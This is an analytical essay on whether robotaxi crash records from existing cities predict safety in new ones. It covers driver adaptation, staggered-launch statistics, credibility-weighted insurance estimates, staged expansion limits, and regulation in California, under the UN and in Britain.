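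If B opens a year later, its residents meet version 2 with no experience of the cars. B's rate should then start at 2.0 if A's rate fell because of adaptation, and at 1.8 if it fell because of the software or the calendar.

That test relies on the two cities being equally dangerous, which a real analyst would not know. Suppose B starts at 2.0. A's residents may have adapted, or the software may have cut the rate by 0.2 while B's streets are more dangerous by the same amount. Another year of data may not distinguish these explanations, since both would still fit if A fell to 1.6 and B to 1.8.

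The reason is simple algebra. If city $c$ opened in year $L_c$, its residents have had $t-L_c$ years of exposure in year $t$. If each year of exposure changes the rate by $g$, the total effect is

$$g\,(t-L_c) = g\,t - g\,L_c$$

The term $gt$ is the same in every city, so it looks like a software update or a change in the weather, while $gL_c$ never changes within a city, so it looks like a difference between places. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) proves a related result for studies in which every place eventually gets the treatment. If the analysis allows a separate effect for each period before and after treatment, it cannot identify a steady trend in that effect, even when places start treatment at different times.

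Curved trends are easier to identify. Suppose the rate in each city falls for a year after launch and then stays level. If adaptation is the cause, the rate levels off the same length of time after launch in each city, whereas a software improvement would make it level off on the same date everywhere. Opening cities in random order would also help, because the early cities would then not be systematically easier to drive in than the late ones.

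### Staggered launches

*Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey of methods, notes that when places start a treatment at different times, researchers can, under some assumptions, separate effects that build up over time from differences between calendar periods. Medical researchers use a randomised version of this design called the stepped-wedge trial, in which clinics or towns receive a treatment in random order until all have it. Nickless, Voysey and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed effects approach to the analysis of the stepped wedge cluster randomised*, distinguish between "calendar time", counted from the start of the study, and "exposure time", counted from the start of treatment at each site, either of which can affect the outcome.

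Analysts have traditionally assumed that the treatment works at once and that its effect stays constant. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, warn that this assumption can produce severely misleading estimates when the effect depends on exposure time. In an invented example of this error, researchers count cut-ins among all traffic in two towns, A and B, for three months. Robotaxis arrive in A in month 2 and in B in month 3. In each town, they add one cut-in an hour in their first month and four in their second.

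Between months 1 and 2, cut-ins per hour rise by one in A and stay level in B, so the robotaxis seem to add one. Between months 2 and 3, they rise by one in B but by three in A, so the launch in B seems to remove two. The traditional analysis averages the two results, which gives a reduction of 0.5 cut-ins per hour, even though the robotaxis increased cut-ins every month. Estimating a separate effect for each month since launch avoids the mistake.

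Comparing a city with places that get the service later does not account for people who react before the launch. *Distributional Difference-in-Differences Models with Multiple Time Periods* (2024) points out that places treated later may change their behaviour in advance, in which case places that are never treated can be a better comparison. Residents of the next robotaxi city, for example, may have watched videos of the cars or driven among them elsewhere. A city that never gets the service can provide figures on ordinary traffic, but it has no robotaxi crashes to compare.

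The software also has to stay fixed while exposure grows, but an operator would find it hard to justify withholding an update that prevents crashes for the sake of a study. It could instead run both versions in one city for a few weeks and assign them to cars at random each day. Residents would have the same exposure to the service whichever version they met, so the comparison would measure the update's immediate effect, which analysts could subtract from the longer trend. This correction would not account for habits that people form later in response to the new version.

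Even an update that reaches every city on the same day can be informative, because habits take time to form. *Do E-Scooter Speed Governance Policies Reduce Harsh Acceleration and Deceleration?* (2026) studies one such change. In December 2023, the scooter company Swing withdrew its fastest riding mode, which had no speed governor, from all 52 of its cities, and the mode's share of trips fell from 54.6 to 1.4 per cent within a month. Some cities had used the mode much more than others, so the study tests whether harsh acceleration and braking changed more in the cities that had used it most, assuming all the cities would otherwise have followed the same trend.

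A robotaxi analyst could do the same to measure the effect of a software update that affects only left turns, by comparing cities where the cars make many left turns with cities where they make few. A slow change that remained after subtracting that effect would be a better candidate for adaptation, although new routes could also cause it.

### Comparisons on the same street

Researchers can control for many differences between places by comparing how drivers treat a robotaxi and a human-driven car on the same street at the same moment, as the study of cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars did. The weather, local driving culture and reporting rule are then the same for both vehicles.

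They don't share a driving style, though, and that can invalidate the comparison, as it may have in the cut-in study. Averages can also hide differences in how drivers react. Rahmani and colleagues cite a study in which aggressive and moderate drivers became more aggressive around automated cars and other drivers did not. A city with more aggressive drivers could therefore show a larger effect without any more exposure.

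Adaptation is a change over time, so a single comparison of this kind can't show it. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison each month after launch to see whether the difference between the two kinds of vehicle grows or shrinks. Steady features of the street and of the robotaxi's driving would not affect that trend, provided that the software and the routes stayed the same.

#### A warning from a truck simulator

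The mix of vehicles that drivers meet can also change. In the truck simulator, the share of following time spent at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5 to 18.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues traced the fall to drivers spending more of their following time behind trucks, up from 8 to 48 per cent, rather than to growing caution.

Their conclusion that the change in mix explains the whole effect is slightly stronger than their figures support. With the fewest trucks, drivers kept short gaps for 29.4 per cent of the time they spent behind cars and 16.0 per cent of the time they spent behind trucks. At those rates, drivers in the mix with the most trucks would have kept short gaps 23 per cent of the time, so the change in mix accounts for roughly half of the fall. The rest comes from slightly longer gaps behind both types, which could easily be chance but could also be a small adaptation that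 63 drivers were too few to reveal.

Every truck in the simulator was automated, so the experiment also can't show whether drivers kept back because of the automation or the truck's size. Following distances around a growing robotaxi fleet could mislead in the same way, so analysts should report them separately for each type of vehicle ahead.

Each person in the experiment drove four times, and the average gap shrank by 0.13 seconds with each drive as people got used to the simulator. Chen and colleagues randomised the order of the four truck levels, so this practice effect did not distort the comparison much. If everyone had started with few trucks and ended with many, practice would have shrunk the gap by 0.39 seconds by the last drive, hiding the 0.34-second increase between the lowest and highest truck levels. In a real city, the fleet usually grows while residents are getting used to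 it, and researchers cannot randomise the order of exposure.

### Marked and unmarked cars

Researchers can remove the problem of driving style by sending out identical cars and making only some of them look automated. The Dutch experiment did this by labelling a Prius as self-driving. To study adaptation, researchers could repeat the test in a city where robotaxis have run for years and one where they have just arrived. Comparing the label's effect in the two cities would cancel out the effect of any local habit that applies equally to all cars.

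The test measures only reactions that depend on recognising the car. People who respond to a robotaxi's smooth braking would respond the same way to both versions, so the test would miss their adaptation. Because recognition may differ between cities, researchers would have to measure separately whether drivers noticed the label.

If a human drives the marked car, a long trial could distort the results, because residents would learn how that human drives rather than how a robotaxi does. If the marked car is an actual robotaxi, the sensors on the matching unmarked car must be hidden, which is difficult with current designs.

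### The same treatment for old and new users

Online companies have a cleaner way to isolate what people learn, which is to give long-exposed and newly exposed users the same thing on the same day. Any difference in behaviour then comes from past experience. The best-known example is Google's research on "ads blindness", in which people who have seen poor advertisements learn to ignore later ones. In the opposite effect, "ads sightedness", people who have seen good advertisements learn to pay more attention to later ones.

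In an ordinary A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the existing version, A, and others a new version, B. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, report that the immediate effect of B on clicks was often much larger than the effect of learning, and that it shifted with the seasons and with other updates. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for those shifts with a statistical model.

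Their solution was to show both groups the same version for a period after the test. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had seen before. This gave reliable results, but only at the end of a test that could last several months.

To follow learning as it happened, they also took a new random sample each day from a large pool of users who normally saw A, and showed those users B for that day only. They compared this sample with users who had been seeing B all along. Because both groups saw B on the same day, the season and other updates affected them equally.

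In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report that users' willingness to click moved gradually to a new level after each of ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. These shifts followed similar curves, fast at first and then slower. They attribute the shifts mainly to the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked, including the pages they linked to. Google used the research to cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search by about half. A short test might have favoured showing more advertisements, because it would have ended before users learned to ignore them.

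Google identified users by cookies, small files that a browser stores and people can delete, so users who keep a cookie for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that advertisement quality predicted how much users learned, which a fault in the cookies would hardly explain, and that other checks also supported the method. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) studied how members' behaviour on LinkedIn, a professional network, changes with the advertisements they see. Members have accounts, which last longer than cookies.

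#### Why not just watch the effect over time?

*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) explains Google's method with three groups and compares it with a Microsoft method that needs fewer resources. The outcome in these invented figures is clicks per user.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never sees the new design | 10 | 8 |
| Sees it in both months | 13 | 9 |
| Sees it only in month 2 | 10 | 10 |

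In month 2, people who had already used the new design clicked 9 times, and people seeing it for the first time clicked 10 times, so learning reduced clicks by one. The simpler method, which uses only the top two groups, would put the reduction at two, because the design added three clicks in month 1 and one in month 2. The other click was lost because the design itself worked less well in month 2, adding only two clicks among people who had never seen it.

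Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but consider large seasonal errors rare in practice. Their method needs no change to the experiment and detects learning with fewer users. They describe a test on Microsoft's news page in which a button for the Outlook website opened a mail app instead. Clicks on the button rose by 28 per cent, then dropped rapidly each day. The researchers think people kept clicking because they expected the website to open, until they learned that the button had changed.

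They also warn against simply sorting users by how many days they have used a product. People who have used it on the most days tend to be the most loyal, so an apparent effect of experience may only reflect who they are. Residents who meet robotaxis most often probably differ from others too, for instance by driving more in the city centre.

Drivers visiting from cities without robotaxis are the closest an operator can get to a fresh sample of drivers with no experience of them. Researchers could compare how these visitors and local drivers treat the same robotaxis on the same street, using the region on the number plate as a rough guide to who is visiting. Visitors drive differently from locals anyway, so the researchers would also need to compare how the two groups treat human-driven cars, and subtract that difference.

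### When the benchmark moves

All these comparisons need something that adaptation has left unchanged. If people change how they behave in general, the comparison group changes as well.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. From then on, the AI was switched on or off depending on the date, as part of a randomised trial. The study compared how often examinations without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The same 19 doctors did the examinations in both periods, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

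| Examinations | Number | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than detection without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than detection before AI was introduced. Chance could explain either difference. The fall in detection without AI, from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards, is harder to attribute to chance (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the AI and paid less attention without it. They suggest that part of the average 8.1-point gain from AI in earlier randomised trials may reflect a decline in the control groups.

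The Polish study can't establish that cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists time trends, seasons and a different mix of patients as other possible explanations. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to do nearly twice as many examinations, so busier doctors may have found less. The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but it was largest at the two centres that started with the highest rates, a pattern that chance tends to produce.

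A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards, which was not significantly different from the rate before AI.

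The two results are compatible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any decline may be temporary. But doctors in a trial's control group also use AI on other days, and even a temporary decline in their performance would make the AI look better than it is.

Human drivers are the control group for robotaxis, but robotaxis can change how people drive. Suppose robotaxis have 1 crash per million miles and human drivers have 4, so the robotaxi rate is 75 per cent lower. If drivers who have learned to cut in front of robotaxis start doing it to one another, the human rate might rise to 5. The robotaxi rate would then be 80 per cent lower, although robotaxis were no safer and the streets were more dangerous. If robotaxis instead calmed the traffic and the human rate fell to 3, the difference would shrink to 67 per cent.

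Analysts could keep using the human crash rate from before the launch, but it would go out of date as cars and roads changed. Tracking human crash rates in similar cities without robotaxis would help correct for this. Robotaxis are still a small share of most cities' traffic, so their effect on the human rate is probably small.

### The missing data

To separate the effects of adaptation from those of software changes, analysts need data on miles driven and crashes for each city, month and software version. Operators can compile these figures from their fleet records, but Waymo's public results and the federal crash reports leave some of them out. Analysts would also need to know when routes and reporting rules changed, and to have recordings of ordinary traffic from before the launch, which a city could make with roadside cameras.

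Crashes alone are too rare for this work. At one crash per million miles, an analyst would need about 350 million miles of driving before a change and another 350 million after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent fall in the crash rate. Waymo's whole fleet had driven fewer than 350 million miles by June 2026. If near misses happened once every thousand miles, 350,000 miles in each period would be enough.

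Robotaxis' sensors can record such events, as Swing's scooters record harsh braking. But near misses are useful only if they predict crashes, and different measures of risk can give different results. In the truck simulator, the time spent at short gaps fell by more than a third, while how often drivers came within 1.5 seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead barely changed. The definition of a near miss also can't depend on how hard the robotaxi brakes, because a software update could then change the count even if people drove the same way. Distances and closing speeds would be better measures, and outside researchers could check them if operators released the recordings with dates and software versions.

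## How should safety in a new place be forecast and then checked?

Operators, insurers and regulators have to decide about a new city before researchers can separate adaptation from software updates. They need a forecast based on the places that already have the service, and a quick way to tell if that forecast is wrong. An American energy-saving programme gives some idea of how such forecasts go wrong.

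### Early sites are rarely typical

Opower, working with electricity utilities, sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied 111 randomised trials of the programme, covering 8.6 million households. Forecasts based on detailed household data from the first ten sites substantially overstated the energy savings at the next 101.

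Utilities in areas with more environmentalists were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded to it more strongly. Allcott explains that utilities also started with the households that used the most energy, so the effect shrank as they extended the programme to others. More trials at similar sites would not have removed either bias.

The early trials were still useful. The World Bank's *Towards a more systematic approach to external validity* points out that non-experimental estimates were much more misleading about the programme than the results from the first ten sites.

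Robotaxi operators choose their early sites too. Phoenix, Waymo's first city, has dry weather and wide, straight streets. Residents of cities that welcome robotaxis early may also be more patient with them. Within a city, operators tend to add harder places such as airports later.

Waymo's published figures are consistent with a modest bias of this kind. Phoenix had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the four other areas together had about 0.73. A forecast based on Phoenix alone would have been 23 per cent too low, although chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

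### Weighing a city's record against the others

An insurer that covers a robotaxi fleet has to decide how far to trust each city's own record. Actuaries handle this with *credibility theory*, which combines a city's own rate with the average for all cities:

$$\text{estimate} = Z\times\text{own rate} + (1-Z)\times\text{overall rate}, \qquad Z = \frac{w}{w+K}$$

Here $w$ is the number of miles driven in the city. The constant $K$ is larger when a city's rate varies more from one period to the next, and smaller when the cities' underlying rates differ more.

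*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied this to 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the federal government between June 2025 and April 2026. The fleet drove about 116 million miles in the four cities over that period. The reports include many minor crashes, so the overall crash rates are much higher than Waymo's injury crash rates.

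| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate per million | Weight $Z$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.394 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.455 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.315 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.115 | 6.12 |

The overall rate is 5.59, so the estimate for Phoenix is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59 = 4.37. The weights imply that $K$ is about 56 million miles, which is how far a fleet must drive in a city before that city's own record counts for half of the estimate.

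That is a surprisingly long distance. If a city's rate varied over time only by chance, Phoenix's 134 crashes would determine its rate to within about 17 per cent, and its own record should get nearly all the weight. But Jang measured how much the rates varied between quarters and software versions, and they varied far more than chance alone would produce. Some of this could be adaptation, since a city's rate is less stable while its drivers are changing their habits. Some could come from errors in the mileage.

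Jang estimated each city's mileage from its share of all the driving Waymo had done by December 2025. Phoenix, the oldest service, had 40 per cent of that total, and Austin had 6 per cent. Subtracting the December totals from Waymo's June 2026 figures gives Phoenix only about 26 per cent of the four cities' miles in the first half of 2026, and Austin 11 per cent. If that split applied to the whole study period, the crash rate would be about 4.5 instead of 2.9 in Phoenix and about 5.7 instead of 10.2 in Austin, which would remove most of the difference between the two cities.

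Credibility weighting is a reasonable way to set an insurance price, but a poor way to detect that a new city has an unusually high crash rate. Suppose the city's true rate is twice the overall rate. After 8.6 million miles, the distance Waymo had driven in Atlanta by June 2026, the fleet would have had about 96 crashes instead of the expected 48, a difference much too large to be chance. But with $K$ at 56 million, the estimate for the city would rise only from 5.59 to 6.33 crashes per million miles.

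### Forecasting for a city with no record

For a city with no miles, $Z$ is zero and the formula gives the overall average. Jang tries to improve on this by giving more weight to data from cities that resemble the new one.

The method divides seven cities into 5,239 hexagons about 460 metres across. It describes each by its roads, junctions, population, land use and past crashes. A small neural network then learns to group hexagons where human drivers crash at similar rates. Averaging the results over each city gives a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of cities. Boston's similarity to San Francisco is 0.87, and Miami's is 0.80.

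Let $\alpha$ measure how far a city's crash rate, on a logarithmic scale, differs from what its roads, weather and hours of driving would predict. If there were only one existing city, with similarity $s$ to the new one, the new city's value would have

$$\text{mean } s\,\alpha_{\text{old}}, \qquad \text{variance } \sigma^2(1-s^2)$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much cities generally vary. The greater the similarity, the more the forecast relies on the old city and the narrower its range becomes. With several existing cities, the same calculation uses all the similarities at once.

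| City | Most similar existing city | Forecast crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco (0.80) | 0.68 | 0.045–11.3 |
| Boston | San Francisco (0.87) | 1.18 | 0.14–8.3 |
| Denver | Austin (0.76) | 0.98 | 0.20–3.9 |

The forecast for Miami runs from one crash every 22 million miles to one every 88,000, a range too wide to be much use. The central forecasts are also suspiciously low. Miami's is a tenth of the rate in San Francisco, the city it most resembles, and all three central forecasts are well below Phoenix's 2.90, the lowest rate observed anywhere.

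The likely cause is that the formula Jang printed for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. Jang's model for existing cities includes this effect, and for the version in almost all the crash reports it multiplies the rate by about six. Restoring it would raise the forecasts to roughly 4.2 for Miami, 7.2 for Boston and 6.0 for Denver, all within the range of the existing cities. The omission also affects Jang's example of how to update a forecast, which treats three crashes in the first million miles as a bad result, although three would be normal or better at the rates in the four existing cities.

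The similarity measure has not yet been shown to improve forecasts. Jang left out each of the four cities in turn and forecast its crashes from the other three. A single rate for all cities did very badly, and models that allowed for differences between cities did much better. Using the learned similarity did no better than treating all the cities as equally similar, so the improvement came from allowing for differences rather than from predicting how a new city would differ.

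Four cities are too few to show whether the similarity measure beats a simpler one. Jang ran simulations in which the similarity measure was correct by design and each city had about 40 crashes, and needed about twelve cities for an 80 per cent chance of showing that it was better. The test would need more cities if real ones follow the measure less closely. Waymo publishes crash rates for only five areas so far, and at the overall rate it would take about 7 million miles of driving in a city to produce 40 crashes.

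None of the model's variables describes how local drivers treat robotaxis or how long they have lived with them. In an existing city, $\alpha$ absorbs the effect of those habits along with everything else the model leaves out. The forecast for a new city is therefore based partly on drivers' habits in the cities it resembles. The invented towns A and B had identical streets and traffic, so their similarity would be 1 and the model would forecast A's rate for B with no additional uncertainty, but B ended up with twice as many cut-ins.

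### When a system counts as "proven in use"

In a *proven in use* argument, engineers accept a component for a new product because it has worked well for a long time elsewhere. The argument requires that the component has not changed, that the new conditions are similar to the old ones, and that someone would have recorded any failures.

AI systems often don't meet the first condition. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on language models that other companies update, sometimes without notice. The owner of such an application can't keep using the version that has the good record. A robotaxi operator controls its own software but updates it often.

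A change in conditions is easier to deal with if the difference is measurable. Suppose the source site has a share $p_i$ of its miles in condition $i$, such as narrow streets, and the target site has a share $q_i$. If each condition is equally dangerous in both places, the target's crash rate can't exceed the source's rate multiplied by the largest increase in any condition's share:

$$\lambda_B \le \lambda_A\,\max_i\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

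In the earlier example of wide and narrow streets, half of A's miles and 80 per cent of B's were on narrow streets, so the multiplier is 1.6. A's starting rate of 2.0 crashes per million miles therefore limits B's starting rate to at most 3.2, and the actual rate was 2.6. Calculating this limit doesn't require knowing how A's crashes were divided between the two kinds of street. But if B has snow and A has none, the multiplier is infinite and A's record sets no limit on B's rate.

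Adaptation can also break the limit. A's rate after adaptation, 1.4, would limit B's to 2.24, but B's rate rose to 3.4.

#### Reasoning from the least favourable assumption

Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Xingyu Zhao, who study the reliability of safety-critical systems, have worked with others on *conservative Bayesian* methods for carrying forward confidence from earlier evidence. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate the result under the least favourable assumptions that fit those beliefs. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, they would first have to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which few people could justify for a new city.

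Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident that a robotaxi's software has no serious fault that the new city could expose, such as driving past stopped school buses. If there is a fault, it causes failures at some constant but unknown rate $r$. After $t$ miles without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next $s$ miles is

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{-rt}\,(1-e^{-rs})}{0.9+0.1\,e^{-rt}}$$

A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have appeared already, and one that causes very rare failures probably won't appear in the next stage. The worst case is therefore a fault that causes failures at a rate somewhere in between. If the next stage is as long as all the driving so far, the chance of a failure in it is at most 2.6 per cent, whatever the distance. If it is ten times as long, the limit is 7.3 per cent. With no earlier driving in the city, the limit is the full 10 per cent.

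The calculation supports expanding in stages, each no longer than all the previous ones together. The limit depends heavily on the engineers' initial confidence. If they were only 50 per cent confident, the limit for a stage that doubles the total distance would be 17 per cent.

But the formula assumes that $r$ stays constant. If residents gradually learn to exploit the cars, trouble-free miles from the first months are weaker evidence about the next stage than the formula implies.

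### How many miles would be enough?

If crashes happen at a rate of $r$ per million miles, the chance of having none in $n$ million miles is $e^{-rn}$. That chance falls to 5 per cent when $rn$ is about 3. So if a fleet has driven $n$ million miles without a crash, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its crash rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". To show that some type of crash happens less than 0.21 times per million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without one.

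Even a very safe service could easily fail that test. If its true rate were half the limit, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving 14 million miles without such a crash.

The table shows how much could be learned from a fleet after driving different distances, assuming no crashes and one near miss every thousand miles.

| Miles driven in the new city | Crash rate ruled out, per million miles | Near misses |
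|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Above 120 | 25 |
| 1 million | Above 3 | 1,000 |
| 8.6 million | Above 0.35 | 8,600 |
| 14.3 million | Above 0.21 | 14,300 |

No operator could drive 14 million miles in a city before opening there, and other drivers might behave differently around a test fleet than around a full service. An operator therefore has to collect much of the evidence after launch, while the service is still small enough to limit the harm if the forecast is wrong.

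### Growing in stages

Waymo has long entered new places gradually. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how people first drive the cars, then the cars drive themselves with a trained operator on board, and finally they drive with nobody at the wheel. The company decides whether it is ready for each combination of place, vehicle and type of service.

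The early stages can reveal faults in the software, but they provide little evidence about adaptation. Other drivers may treat a car with someone at the wheel as an ordinary car. A small fleet spread over a large city also gives most residents little chance to learn how it behaves. An operator could observe adaptation earlier by concentrating its first cars in one district, where the same people would meet them every day. It would need to keep the fleet there for several months, because people might still be adapting when the first results came in.

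Near misses and cut-ins would give the earliest warning. Cut-ins reflect people's habits better than hard braking does, because a software update alone can change how often a vehicle brakes hard. If cut-ins rose steadily while the software stayed the same, the operator would have a reason to pause before crashes increased.

Limits work best if the operator and regulator agree on them before launch, when neither has a bad result to explain away. Suppose they forecast 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is Waymo's overall rate, and agree to stop adding cars if there are six or more in the first 3 million miles. If the forecast is right, they will stop adding cars by mistake about 2 per cent of the time. If the true rate is three times the forecast, they will stop only slightly more than half the time.

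A limit on near misses would reveal a problem much sooner. If the forecast is one near miss every thousand miles, the fleet should have about 100 in its first 100,000 miles. A limit of 130 would rarely stop a service that matched the forecast, but would stop one with a 50 per cent higher rate about 94 per cent of the time. The operator would first have to check at its older sites that near misses predict crashes.

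### What regulators require in a new area

California has some of the most specific rules for autonomous vehicles. Under regulations its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer a commercial service. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company must complete 50,000 test miles in each testing phase for cars, or 500,000 in each for heavy trucks.

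A company needs an amended permit to extend an existing self-driving service to a new area in California. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires an updated *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The company must also drive 25,000 test miles on public roads throughout the area and conditions it intends to serve. Heavy trucks must complete 250,000 test miles, of which up to 200,000 may come from other states or countries if the company reports on them as California requires.

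At Waymo's average rate, a fleet would have about a one in 60 chance of an injury crash in 25,000 miles. A test drive of that length can therefore expose common faults, but it can't show whether Waymo's crash rate will hold in the new area.

A company must also apply for an amendment if it changes the vehicle model, road types, operating hours or level of automation, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or removes a restriction, such as one on driving in bad weather. The list doesn't include new driving software. A company therefore needs approval to use its existing software in a new district, but the list doesn't require approval to introduce new software where it already operates, even though either change could make its existing record a poor guide to safety.

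California's powers after launch are more useful for dealing with adaptation. Companies must report their mileage, collisions and hard braking, and the California DMV can reduce the number of cars in an area, shrink the area, or cut the hours of service. It can lift these limits once the company shows it has fixed the problem. These powers would let the state restrict a service whose results were getting worse, but the rules for extending a service don't require the company to agree in advance on the results that would trigger a limit.

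The United Nations' vehicle regulation forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, for countries with different approval systems. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and will treat it as adopted after a six-month period for objections.

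According to negotiation records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after launch than on tests with a pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the Global Technical Regulation sets no numerical performance standard. For example, the regulation requires that the system's driving not cause a collision, but it doesn't specify how many miles a manufacturer needs to demonstrate this.

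The UN Regulation belongs to an agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals, so it relies on safety evidence transferring between countries. It compares an automated system with a "competent and careful" human driver. Draft guidance allows for some local differences, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that manufacturers explain how they apply this standard in different countries. That would cover differences in how good drivers behave in Paris and Tokyo, but not how drivers in either city change their behaviour after the cars arrive.

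The European Commission has since suggested amendments. GlobalAutoRegs lists its October 2026 proposals for an emergency recovery plan in case a whole fleet fails and for measurable criteria to classify incidents. Both would make it easier to agree on the limits at which a service should stop.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives local bodies a more direct role. A permit for an automated passenger service specifies where the service may operate, and a service resembling a taxi needs the consent of the local licensing authority. The Act also requires the government to set safety principles aimed at ensuring that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes Britain's roads safer.

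That second aim comes closer to covering adaptation than the Californian and UN requirements described here. If robotaxis met the standard of a careful driver and had few crashes, but led people to drive more dangerously around one another, Britain's roads might be no safer overall. But the aim applies to the whole country, so bad results in one city might not show up in the national figures. None of these requirements obliges a company to forecast how residents will respond to its cars, or to report results by how long people have lived with them.

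### Should operators have to prove safety again in every city?

Operators have good reasons to resist repeating the whole process. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) warns that permit changes bring more test miles and paperwork, so companies may have to allow time for both whenever they change their operations. The UN Economic Commission for Europe, quoted by UN News (2026), similarly argues that shared rules avoid "fragmented national approaches" and help companies expand safely.

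Delay can also cause deaths and injuries. Waymo's published figures imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. If people drove 14 million miles that robotaxis could have driven, there would be about 43 more injury crashes. This estimate depends on Waymo's benchmark and assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a human-driven one, but some trips would otherwise have been made by bus or not at all.

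Advances in simulation may reduce the need for local test driving. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a simulated driver on recordings from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its destination in only 42 per cent of them. The researchers then let it practise on a map of Singapore, with basic information such as speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of local drivers, and its success rate rose to over 90 per cent.

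This suggests that a map contains much of what a system needs to know about a new city. But the test scenes lasted only nine seconds, and a failure rate of up to 10 per cent is far too high for real streets. Every car in the training also used the same driving program. The program could learn from this how to turn at a Singapore junction, but not how the city's drivers would treat a robotaxi after a year.

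Waymo's fairly steady crash rates across five areas support lighter requirements for another American city with similar roads and weather. They provide much weaker support for a city with snow, different traffic rules or a fleet run by another company. Either way, more test driving before launch would reveal little about adaptation. A regulator could reasonably require fewer test miles if the company provides a written forecast, starts slowly, and reports monthly figures on cut-ins and crashes for each city and software version.
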